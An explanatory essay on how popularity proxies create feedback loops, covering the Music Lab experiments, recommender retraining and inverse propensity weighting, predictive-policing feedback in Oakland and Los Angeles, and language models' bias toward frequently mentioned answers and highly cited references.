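In a real market, nobody can tell how popular a song would have become if people had not seen its popularity. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, solved this problem by running the same market several times. Their website, Music Lab, had 48 songs by almost unknown bands, and visitors could listen to a song, rate it and then download it for free.

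The website assigned a fifth of its visitors to an independent group, who saw no information about other people's choices. It divided the rest equally among eight "worlds", and visitors to each world saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
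| Dates | October to December 2004 | December 2004 to March 2005 |
| Participants | 7,149 | 7,192 |
| Layout in the eight worlds | Grid in random order, with counts | Single column sorted by downloads, with counts |
| Downloads in total | 8,203 | 10,298 |

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group. The inequality was greater in the second experiment, where the layout made popularity harder to ignore. Which songs became hits also differed between worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured this by the average difference in a song's share of downloads between pairs of worlds, which was larger than the difference between random halves of the independent group. Since the songs, the starting counts and the kinds of people were the same in every world, knowing more about the songs could not have removed this unpredictability.

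They measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. The best songs never did very badly in the eight worlds and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Popularity in such a market is therefore a real but noisy proxy for quality, and the noise does not average out as more people join, because later visitors respond to earlier ones.

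Visible counts may have worked mainly by changing which songs people tried, rather than how much they liked them. In the first experiment, visitors to the eight worlds downloaded 30 per cent of the songs they listened to, and the independent group downloaded 29 per cent. In the second, the rates were 40 and 39 per cent. Similar overall rates could still mask differences for individual songs.

The comparison between the two experiments is less well controlled than the comparison within each, because Salganik and colleagues recruited from different parts of the same youth website, and the share of women rose from 36 to 74 per cent. They think this had little effect on the results. They also expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and friends who share opinions.

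In a later experiment in the same kind of market, *Leading the Herd Astray*, 12,207 participants saw false counts that reversed the songs' true popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the reversal did not sustain itself across the market as a whole. The experiment changed the proxy directly, as adding random links to a gene does, but the people who saw the false counts then produced real ones.

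### Retraining on the system's own output

Music Lab sorted songs by one count for everyone, whereas most commercial recommenders personalise their suggestions and retrain on the responses. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, ten new items arrived and each user consumed one item. Users chose the item with the highest score, which was their expected enjoyment multiplied by n^(−0.8), where n was the item's place in the recommender's list. An item in tenth place therefore had to appeal to a user about six times as much as the item in first place to be chosen over it.

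Chaney and colleagues compared four types of recommender, based respectively on overall popularity, item attributes, the choices of a user's friends, and matrix factorization. As reference points, they used a random recommender and an ideal one based on each user's true tastes. They measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had consumed. Some similarity is desirable, since people with similar tastes should choose similar things, so they compared the results with those under the ideal recommender.

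Recommenders trained only once made users slightly too similar, but similarity then returned to the ideal level. When retrained at every step, all four recommenders made users more similar than the ideal recommender did, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users who got less enjoyment from the system tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's. The popularity recommender made the population as a whole most alike. Matrix factorization and the attribute-based method had similar effects on users, but matrix factorization concentrated consumption on fewer items, so a system with personalised lists can still make the market more unequal.

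The simulation depends on a formula for how strongly people respond to position in a list, though Chaney and colleagues obtained the same results with other formulas. It also holds tastes fixed, which excludes the possibility that people come to enjoy what they are shown. Researchers have looked for natural experiments in data from live platforms, but Chaney and colleagues consider it unclear how far those results generalise.

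A loop of this kind also biases later tests. Data from a website that used one recommender will favour new recommenders that resemble it, because the old one's suggestions were the easiest items for users to click on. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a widely used dataset from a website that recommends films by matrix factorization and related methods. These methods will probably look better on MovieLens data than they would elsewhere.

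### Weighting each response by its chance of being seen

Developers can correct for exposure if they know how likely each user was to see each item. *Inverse propensity weighting* divides each recorded response by its *propensity*, the probability that it was recorded. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) borrowed this method from medical statistics, where doctors' choices determine which patients receive a drug.

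Let there be U users and I items. Let δᵤᵢ be the quantity of interest for user u and item i, such as the error of a predicted rating. Let Oᵤᵢ be 1 if the website has recorded the user's response and 0 if not, and let Pᵤᵢ be the probability that Oᵤᵢ = 1. The estimate of the average over all pairs is

R̂ = (1/UI) Σᵤᵢ Oᵤᵢ · δᵤᵢ / Pᵤᵢ.

Only Oᵤᵢ is random, and its average value is Pᵤᵢ. Each term therefore averages Pᵤᵢ · δᵤᵢ / Pᵤᵢ = δᵤᵢ, so on average the estimate equals the true average. This works for any pattern of exposure as long as no probability is zero. If every user has a 90 per cent chance of seeing A and a 10 per cent chance of seeing B, the weighted clicks are 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 20/0.1 = 200 for B, the correct totals.

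But being right on average is not the same as being right in a particular case. If L people would like an item and each independently sees it with probability P, the estimate of L has variance

L · (1 − P) / P.

The standard deviation is about 3 for A and about 42 for B. If B's probability were one in a thousand, there would be an 82 per cent chance that none of its 200 potential fans saw it, and the estimate would be zero. If at least one of them did see it, the estimate would be at least 1,000. The method is therefore least reliable for obscure items, which most need the correction.

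A common compromise is to divide the weighted sum by the total of the weights, Σ Oᵤᵢ/Pᵤᵢ, instead of by UI. This usually reduces the variance but adds a small bias.

Schnabel and colleagues tested the plain and weighted averages on film ratings, using a model to fill in the missing ratings so that they could calculate the true errors. They then revealed 5 per cent of the ratings, with high ratings more likely to appear. One of their artificial predictors wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. The plain average over the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, so it ranked the worse predictor as better. People seldom rate films they dislike, so the revealed ratings included few of that predictor's mistakes. The weighted estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026, matching the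 true errors.

They then trained a matrix factorization model with the weights and tested it on ratings of randomly chosen items. The average squared error fell from 1.891 to 0.989 for songs on Yahoo, and from 1.202 to 1.093 for coats in an artificial online shop.

The propensities are known when a website chooses what to show at random, with probabilities it sets itself. Usually people also choose what to watch and rate, so the propensities have to be estimated. For the Yahoo songs, Schnabel and colleagues estimated them from a small sample of random ratings. Saito (2019), in *Offline Recommender Learning Meets Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, objects that most websites have no such sample, and argues that the weighted estimates are then badly biased and the resulting recommender performs poorly. This may not always happen, because Schnabel and colleagues improved recommendations for the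 coats without random ratings, using a regression on features of the customers and the coats. But that improvement was much smaller than the one for the songs.

Saito proposed a method that needs no propensities. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training error, and this penalty is large when a model's predictions could behave very differently on the recorded pairs and on pairs drawn at random. The method also works when some pairs had no chance of appearing in the records, in which case dividing by the propensity is impossible.

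### Popularity bias in current systems

Recent work uses the term "popularity bias" for at least three things: how popular the recommended items are, how far recommendations concentrate on a few items, and whether a user's recommendations are more popular than the items that user normally chooses. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, argue for the third, under which a list of hits is not biased for someone who mostly listens to hits.

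A user's mismatch measures how far the popularity distribution of the recommended items is from that of the items in the user's history. If half the recommended items have fewer than 500 recorded uses, then half the items in the history should too, and the two shares should also match at other cutoffs. The mismatch is the average squared difference between the two shares across cutoffs.

Researchers tested SASRec, a widely used neural network that predicts a user's next choice from earlier ones, on place visits in Tokyo, two sets of film ratings and a set of beer reviews. It matched users' tastes for popularity well on the place visits, but on the other three datasets it recommended less popular items than users had been choosing. When recommendations were ranked by popularity, the median item was typically more popular than only about 45 per cent of the items in a user's history.

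This is surprising because researchers in this field mostly worry about the opposite. It may be partly because the lists studied had 100 items, so they probably reached further into the catalogue than the few suggestions most people look at. A user's history also reflects what earlier systems showed that user, so it is an imperfect proxy for taste.

Two methods that made recommendations less popular for every user worsened the mismatch and moderately lowered accuracy. Schirmer and colleagues instead estimated whether each user's recommendations were too popular or not popular enough, and shifted the network's internal activity accordingly. When they capped the loss of accuracy at 10 per cent, this reduced the mismatch by 4 to 16 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed on the place visits and the smaller film dataset, and rose slightly on the beer reviews. When they applied the same shift to every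 user, the mismatch more than doubled on two of the four datasets.

Recommenders built on language models can suggest items from general knowledge and a description of the user's tastes, without a website's click counts. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that these models often have less popularity bias than traditional recommenders when used without further training, but may also amplify existing biases. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) likewise cites work in which language models were less biased than traditional systems and careful prompting reduced the bias further.

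*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) reports that the bias persists. These findings are compatible, since a bias can be weaker than in older systems and still exist. The evidence for persistence is indirect, because it compares how often less popular items appear among a model's wrong and right predictions. A model could do worse on obscure items only because it has less information about them, without a bias toward popular ones.

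Offline results like these make it hard to judge how much accuracy is lost by correcting popularity bias. Schirmer and colleagues measured accuracy by whether a list included the last item in a user's history, and the user may have found that item partly because it was popular. A correction that moves recommendations away from popular items can therefore score lower even if users would like the new suggestions just as much. A website could measure the real loss by showing randomly chosen items a small share of the time and using the responses to test the recommender with and without the correction. The website would lose some clicks, which is probably why public datasets like this are rare.

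## Recorded crime as a stand-in for crime

*Place-based predictive policing* forecasts where in a city crime will happen and sends patrols there. Its target is crime, but police learn of only some of it, so the forecasts use recorded incidents. Residents report some of these, and officers discover others on patrol. Discovered incidents create a feedback loop like the one in recommender systems, because forecasts determine where officers patrol, and the incidents they record there are used to make later forecasts.

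PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, became the most widely used program of this kind in the United States, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026). It borrows a model of earthquake aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its forecast for area r at time t as

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σᵢ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

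where μᵣ is the area's background rate and the tᵢ are the times of its past recorded incidents. Each incident immediately raises the forecast by θω, and the effect then fades at a speed set by ω. The formula contains nothing except records, so it predicts where police will next record an incident.

### Drug records in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an independent estimate of drug use. They built an artificial population with the same make-up as the city's residents, then used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square. Two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. Estimated drug use was spread much more evenly and varied mainly with population density.

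Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the records for each day of 2011. It mostly selected squares that the records already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. They conclude that such a program is "predicting future policing, not future crime".

The estimate places drug users where they live, whereas police record offences where they find them. Lum replies in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. Street dealing could still explain part of the 200-fold gap, so the gap doesn't measure police bias alone. PredPol's customers didn't use it for drug crime. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because they could compare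 the police records with health surveys.

To study feedback, they assumed that police would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those incidents to the data. The algorithm's estimates increasingly concentrated crime in the targeted squares. But the assumption limits this effect, because extra patrols can inflate a square's count by at most a fifth. Whether feedback can grow without such a limit depends on how the number of crimes police find increases with patrols.

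### An urn with two colours

Ensign and colleagues studied this with an urn model of one officer and two districts, A and B:

1. Put one ball in the urn for each past record, red for A and black for B.
2. Each day, draw a ball at random, put it back, and send the officer to the district of that colour.
3. The officer finds an incident with a probability equal to that district's true crime rate, λ_A or λ_B.
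4. If the officer finds one, add another ball of the same colour.

The model makes the generous assumption that police officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go, so any error comes from which places they patrol.

Suppose the two rates are equal and each district starts with one record. The first discovery is equally likely to be in either district. If the first discovery is in A, A has two of the three records, and the next discovery is in A with probability 2/3. The chance that the first three discoveries are all in A is 1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 = 1/4, compared with 1/8 if the officer chose by tossing a coin. After ten discoveries, all eleven splits, from 10–0 to 0–10, are equally likely.

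District A's share of the records eventually settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution whose parameters are the two starting counts. If the districts start with 60 and 40 records, A's final share averages 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. A then has a 98 per cent chance of receiving most of the patrols indefinitely, even though both districts have the same amount of crime. Collecting more data doesn't correct the initial imbalance, because the existing records determine where patrols go and therefore where new crime is recorded.

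Now let the rates be 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. If a and b are the current numbers of records, an average patrol adds λ_A · a/(a + b) to a and λ_B · b/(a + b) to b. In proportion to its size, b therefore grows λ_B/λ_A = 1.1 times as fast as a. Starting from 100 records each, and ignoring chance, this gives

b/100 = (a/100)^1.1.

| Patrols so far | Records in A | Records in B | B's share of the next patrols |
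|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 3,300 | 259 | 285 | 52% |
| 15,300 | 811 | 1,000 | 55% |
| 155,000 | 6,579 | 10,000 | 60% |
| 13 million | 433,000 | 1,000,000 | 70% |

B has 52.4 per cent of the crime. Its share of the urn reaches that figure after about 3,300 patrols and then rises above it. Ensign and colleagues prove that this share goes to 100 per cent. This is causal Goodhart, since each patrol adds to the proxy without adding any crime. But the table shows that B would need about three trillion records to reach a 90 per cent share, so for districts this similar, the starting counts matter far more in practice than the limit.

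Discarding old records speeds up the concentration of patrols. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379, and removed each ball with a probability of 1 per cent a day to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but within 1,000 days it was receiving nearly all of them. Ensign and colleagues report similar results when no balls are removed, but the growth rule above then gives a share of only about 70 per cent after 1,000 days.

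They also paired the first area with a randomly chosen one that had seven records. The randomly chosen area had 1 per cent of the pair's records but an estimated 39 per cent of the drug use, and it too lost almost all its patrols.

Stronger selection also speeds up the feedback loop, as it does with click counts. A hotspot map selects more strongly because it sends patrols to the top-ranked areas instead of dividing them in proportion to past recorded crime.

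### Reports from the public

Residents can report a crime wherever the officer is that day, so their reports keep adding records for the neglected district. Let w be the weight that the program gives to discovered incidents and 1 − w the weight it gives to reported ones, and suppose residents also report at the true rates. In Ensign and colleagues' model, B's share x then settles where

x/(1 − x) = (λ_B/λ_A) · (1 − w + wx)/(1 − wx).

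With crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, a program that uses only reports gives the correct value of x, 52.4 per cent. The value rises to 53.6 per cent if w is 0.5, 62 per cent if w is 0.9 and 91 per cent if w is 0.99. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports can't remove the error entirely. Judging by these figures, though, the remaining error is small unless discoveries dominate the records. The loop should therefore be much weaker for burglary, which victims mostly report, than for drug possession.

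Crime reports are also biased by differences in how often victims go to the police. If two districts have equal crime but victims in one report it half as often, that district accounts for a third of the reports, even without any feedback. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Akpinar and colleagues that simulated this problem for Bogotá. Two forecasting models predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom went to the police.

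### Discounting the busy district

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered incidents before the program sees them. If a fraction x of patrols go to A, the program keeps an incident found in A with probability 1 − x, and one found in B with probability x. An average patrol then adds

- x · λ_A · (1 − x) records for A,
- (1 − x) · λ_B · x records for B.

The incidents kept from A and B are in the ratio λ_A to λ_B whatever x is, so the records come to reflect the true rates. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the program drops nine-tenths of the incidents found there and one-tenth of those found in B. This is a version of the inverse propensity weighting used for recommenders. It wastes data, discarding 82 per cent of all discoveries in this example if the crime rates are equal.

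The method changes only the inputs, so it also works with a program whose internal workings the police can't alter. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated years for each pair of areas. The corrected forecasts were still noisy but stayed around the correct share, whereas the uncorrected ones varied wildly between runs.

The correction accounts only for how often officers visit. If officers search twice as many people per hour in A as in B, discoveries in A may double as a result, and the corrected program would learn the doubled figure.

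### The Los Angeles trial

The main field evidence on racial bias comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which used a randomised trial run in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Either an algorithm or a police analyst, picked at random each day, chose the boxes, and the officers didn't know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and burglary from vehicles.

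The racial and ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Across the three divisions, officers made about 2,250 arrests of Black people on analyst days and 2,160 on algorithm days, after adjustment for the number of days. Total arrests didn't differ significantly either. Inside the boxes, however, arrests nearly doubled:

| Division | Arrests, analyst's boxes | Arrests, algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes |
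|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger number of crimes in the algorithm's boxes, since arrests per crime stayed the same or fell. But that rate counts only recorded crimes. If the officers' presence in those boxes also led them to record more offences, dividing arrests by recorded crime would hide part of the effect.

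The result for whole divisions is good evidence that replacing the analyst with the algorithm didn't noticeably change who was arrested. The result inside the boxes is weaker evidence. Arrests of Black people there rose from 82 to 182, and other arrests rose from 87 to 144. The difference in racial mix was not statistically significant, but with so few arrests, the test could have missed a moderate change.

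The trial could not test for runaway feedback. Each division switched between the two kinds of map at random from day to day, so incidents recorded on one day could influence both kinds of map later. Any bias that built up in the shared records would affect both sides of the comparison. Semsar and colleagues also point out that the analysis did not examine where police became concentrated after long use. It also left out stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and it could not show whether arrests were biased under both kinds of map. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge the last two limits, and say that pessimism may be warranted for forecasts based on arrests or on crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

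The trial and the Oakland simulation are compatible because the urn model predicts a weak feedback loop for reported property crime and a strong one for drug crime.

### Comparison with ordinary hotspot maps

Long before they had forecasting software, police concentrated patrols where they had recorded crime, so the feedback loop may not be specific to algorithms. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, starting from the city's real crime records. They compared PredPol's algorithm with simple hotspot maps in eight settings that differed in the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported any crimes. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime there, so k officers detected it with probability 1 − 0.5^k.

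Both approaches produced feedback. PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest average gap in policing between Black and White neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol's bias grew faster, which could make it worse in the long run. But in five settings, the racial gap in officer deployment changed fastest under a hotspot map that used only the latest month of records. Maps based on a year of records tended to change more slowly, as expected if discarding older records speeds up the feedback.

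The direction of the bias also varied. When the simulation used all types of crime, PredPol and the hotspot maps sometimes moved patrols towards White neighbourhoods. Feedback amplifies whatever imbalance the records contain, so another city can't infer from Oakland's result which neighbourhoods its own system would over-police.

### Present use

Standalone predictive policing products have become much less common in the United States, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. The Los Angeles Police Department dropped PredPol in 2020, after the department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. SoundThinking, a police technology company, has since taken over Geolitica's clients and includes prediction in a wider set of products. The institute describes the approach as promising but unproven, and cites a 2024 review in which only six of 161 studies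 met the review's strictest standard of evidence.

The journalist Aaron Sankin (2023) compared Geolitica's forecasts for a New Jersey police department with reported crimes and found that fewer than 1 per cent of the forecasts were correct. Few small areas see a reported crime in any one shift, so the figure can't be judged without comparing it with the accuracy of forecasts based on simple counts.

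One alternative, *risk terrain modelling*, forecasts crime from features of a place such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. The R Street Institute considers it better supported than the commercial products. It can flag a street with no recorded crime, which a simple count can't do. But if its builders use police records to weight the features, uneven recording can still affect the result.

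Britain is expanding its use of crime forecasting. *Police.AI*, a commentary from the defence and security think tank RUSI, describes predictive analytics as a rapidly growing use of AI that several police forces have already adopted. The UK government wants a crime map operating across England and Wales by 2030. Its second phase, announced in April 2026, will use AI to find where knife crime, violence against women and girls, theft and anti-social behaviour are concentrated at street level, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme to Make Britain's Streets Safer* (2026).

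The map is easier to check for some of these offences than for others. Hospitals treat stab wounds regardless of where police patrol, so their admissions could show whether the map misses places with serious knife crime. Anti-social behaviour has no comparable count. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing the records of similar areas to find places where reporting looks unusual, but warns that the differences between areas don't estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

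## Language models and frequently mentioned answers

A language model, like a crime forecast, learns from records that cover some things far more thoroughly than others. Its records are text. In the main phase of training, it reads a passage up to some point and gives a probability to every possible next word. Training lowers the average of

−ln P(w | c),

where w is the word that actually came next and c is the text before it. As with the model that predicted library loans, this average is lowest when each probability equals the share of cases in which that word follows that text. If 70 per cent of the sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30 per cent with "Sydney", the best predictions are 0.7 and 0.3. The formula has no term for which city is the capital.

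How often an answer appears is a good proxy for whether it is true on most questions, since people who write about a well-known fact usually get it right. It is a poor proxy when the correct answer is rarely mentioned and a wrong one is common.

### A worked question

Suppose a user asks for the birthplace of Ned Varga, an invented basketball player from the small town of Elko, Nevada. In the training text, 5 per cent of statements about players' birthplaces name Chicago and 0.01 per cent name Elko. The model has also picked up a little about Varga from two local news articles, and what it retained is 100 times as likely for a player from Elko as for one from Chicago. Multiplying the prior odds by the strength of this evidence gives the odds of Elko against Chicago:

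(0.0001 / 0.05) × 100 = 0.2.

The model therefore gives Chicago five times the probability of Elko. That is reasonable if each birthplace has the same share in the text as among real players. The model is wrong about Varga, but over many players it would do worse if it ignored how common each birthplace is.

A city's share of mentions may not match its share of players, because writers mention the same few stars repeatedly. Suppose only 1 per cent of players come from Chicago and 0.02 per cent from Elko. The same evidence, which favours Elko by a factor of 100, then gives odds of (0.0002 / 0.01) × 100 = 2 to 1 in favour of Elko. In this case the evidence was enough to favour Elko, and the model went wrong because its prior reflected mentions instead of players.

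A model can also favor a frequently mentioned answer over evidence in the question. Suppose the user adds that Varga went to high school in Nevada, which is 1,000 times as likely for a player from Elko as for one from Chicago. This clue should raise the odds for Elko over Chicago from 0.2 to 200. If the model raises them only threefold, to 0.6, it still answers Chicago.

The way a program picks its answer can favour frequently mentioned answers even more. If it always gives the most probable answer, it will name Chicago for every player it has no information about, so a city with 5 per cent of the mentions gets 100 per cent of these answers. Drawing answers in proportion to their probability would give more variety but fewer correct answers, provided the probabilities are accurate. Later training on human ratings can also reduce variety.

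### Popularity and accuracy

Two studies made the link between frequency and accuracy well known in 2023. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Alex Mallen and colleagues tested models on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, and found that they did better on popular subjects. According to *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024), PopQA measures the popularity of each question's subject and answer by their Wikipedia page views.

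In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the entities in a question and those in its answer. They reported that accuracy rose with this count and that the relationship was causal. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant documents.

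In 2023, Cheongwoong Kang and Jaesik Choi found that language models preferred words that often appear with the subject over the correct answer. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) likewise concludes that models tend to learn which words occur together instead of the fact that connects them. Knowing which words occur together is often enough to answer a simple question, but not to use the fact flexibly in further reasoning.

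To see what models say when they are wrong, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, compared wrong answers with the correct ones. They measured an entity's popularity by its links to Wikipedia pages in different languages. For GPT-3.5, the results on questions it got wrong were:

| | Directors of films | Performers of songs | Birthplaces of basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median popularity of the correct answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
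| Median popularity of the model's answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Distinct answers as a share of wrong answers | 79% | 82% | 13% |

As in the worked question, most of the wrong birthplaces were a few well-known cities, though some repetition is natural because there are fewer cities than film directors. For films, however, the typical wrong director was less well known than the right one. Ni and colleagues report that between 40 and 70 per cent of wrong answers were more popular than the correct answer. But a model that named the director of another film at random would pick someone better known than the right director about half the time, so only the upper end of this range is much evidence of a bias towards popular answers. The bias was strongest for basketball, where the models were least accurate.

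Popularity also helped detect errors. Even a famous answer deserves less trust if it rarely appears with the subject of the question. The models gave their wrong answers an average probability of 0.765, but this fell to 0.254 when Ni and colleagues recalculated confidence using the popularity of the subject and the answer and how often the two appear together.

### Newer models and search

Larger models have improved average performance, but failures on rare knowledge persist, according to a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. *Beyond Questions* (2026) gives figures for three newer models on 600 entities, which it divides into three groups by how many statements the database Wikidata holds about them. The table shows each model's recall of known facts and the precision of its statements:

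| Model | Recall: low, middle, high popularity | Precision: low, middle, high popularity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34%, 34%, 47% | 69%, 64%, 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35%, 37%, 47% | 37%, 43%, 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9%, 9%, 9% | 46%, 43%, 43% |

GPT-5.4 recalled a larger share of the facts about popular entities than about less popular ones, but a smaller share of its statements about popular entities was correct. Popularity can therefore increase how much a model recalls, but it doesn't guarantee that each statement is more reliable.

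Search should help most with rare facts, since one good page can supply what training did not. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model retrieved documents made its accuracy depend less on training frequency. But the documents have to be the right ones. Mallen and colleagues found that the top document was relevant for just 14 per cent of the questions that a model got wrong only when it had a retrieved document. It was often about the wrong entity, such as someone with the same name. For a question about Pierre, the city in South Dakota, the search returned a page about a basketball player called Pierre, and the model gave the right answer only by coincidence.

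Current language models with web search rely heavily on the search results. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that at most about 5 per cent of the web addresses these systems cited came from the model's memory. So any preference for popular sources depends mostly on how the search engine ranks pages and which results the model uses.

### Updating popular facts

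Developers can also change what a model has memorized by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. This can make the model wrong about facts it previously got right. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines which facts are most affected.

Researchers built a network of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities. Each fact points from a subject to an answer, such as from France to Paris. They measured a fact's popularity by the *in-degree* of its answer, which is the number of facts that point to that answer. They then taught four language models false answers, such as Lyon as the capital of France, and asked the models about facts one to five steps away in the network. The *flip rate* is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

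In all four models, facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with rare ones. Name similarity didn't explain this, since its correlation with flipping was only 0.05. Zhang and colleagues tested only facts that each model had first answered correctly, so the result is consistent with the earlier finding that models know less about rare subjects.

One possible explanation is that some of those correct answers were guesses. A model can give the United States as a company's home country because that is the most common answer, without having learned anything about the company. Fine-tuning that makes the common answer slightly less likely could change many of these guesses at once. The test keeps every question the model first answered correctly, so it can't distinguish guesses from facts the model had learned.

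The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that updates *to* popular facts do more damage. Zhang and colleagues report that this pattern was clearest in one model, Qwen3.5-9B, and noisier in the others. But in another of their tests on that model, with ten updates in each group, the average flip rate was 85.1 per cent for updates to rare facts and 80.5 per cent for updates to popular ones. The first step is unreliable because rare facts have few immediate neighbours, but without it the averages are still about 81 and 78 per cent.

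It is also unclear how much of the damage spreads along the links between facts. When Zhang and colleagues taught 100 replacements from a public benchmark to Qwen3.5-9B at once, the model lost 90 per cent of its correct answers to questions that shared no entity with the replacements. That looks more like general damage than errors passing from one fact to the next.

The proposed remedy is to penalise the model during fine-tuning if its answers to a small set of unrelated questions change. In the network test, this lowered the average flip rate from 79.8 to 68.0 per cent when the protected questions had popular answers. The rate fell to 71.6 per cent when they had rare answers and to 74.7 per cent when their answers were drawn at random from outside the hubs. Popularity was therefore useful for choosing which questions to protect, regardless of why popular facts are fragile.

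### How far popularity measures agree

Researchers have measured popularity by page views, document counts, links to Wikipedia pages, database statements and in-degree. Zhang and colleagues checked three such measures against one another for 35,868 entities. The correlations, calculated on logarithms, were:

| Measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| In-degree and frequency in Wikipedia text | 0.413 |
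| In-degree and Wikipedia page views | 0.260 |
| Page views and frequency in Wikipedia text | 0.335 |

The squares of these correlations are 0.17, 0.07 and 0.11, so one measure accounts for at most about a sixth of the variation in another. Agreement was better at the top, where the United States came first on both in-degree and text frequency. But Dell Technologies and the sports broadcaster ESPN each appeared only once in the sample of Wikipedia text, despite having at least 15 facts pointing to them. Agreement across the whole network may differ, since the check left out entities that scored zero on any measure.

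In-degree is a loose proxy for how often something appears in a model's training data. A result for entities that are "popular" by one measure may not hold for those popular by another, and researchers who correct for one kind of popularity may leave much of the others uncorrected.

### References suggested by language models

Citation counts are also useful for studying the tilt towards popular items, because they are available for most published papers and seem related to how often models encounter a paper. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) searched Google for the titles and authors of several thousand papers and found that highly cited papers had more results on average, after removing extreme counts.

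In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the abstracts and introductions of 166 machine learning papers that appeared online after its training data ended. They replaced the citations with anonymous numbers and asked GPT-4 to suggest the references without using search. About 64 per cent of the suggested references existed, and those that did had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the papers' own references. The difference remained after controlling for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

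Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* They asked GPT-4o for 274,951 references for 10,000 papers from many fields, and could match about 43 per cent of the references to real publications. Roughly 90 per cent of the matched references were in the most cited tenth for their field and year. More than 60 per cent were in the top hundredth, over twice the share among the references chosen by humans.

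Only real references have a citation count, and a model may be more likely to garble the title of an obscure paper than of a famous one. The measured bias toward highly cited papers therefore reflects both which papers a model tends to suggest and which it can recall accurately. As a check, the larger study compared the real suggestions with an equal number of the most cited human references for each paper. The suggestions still had higher citation counts, so the loss of obscure papers can't explain the whole difference.

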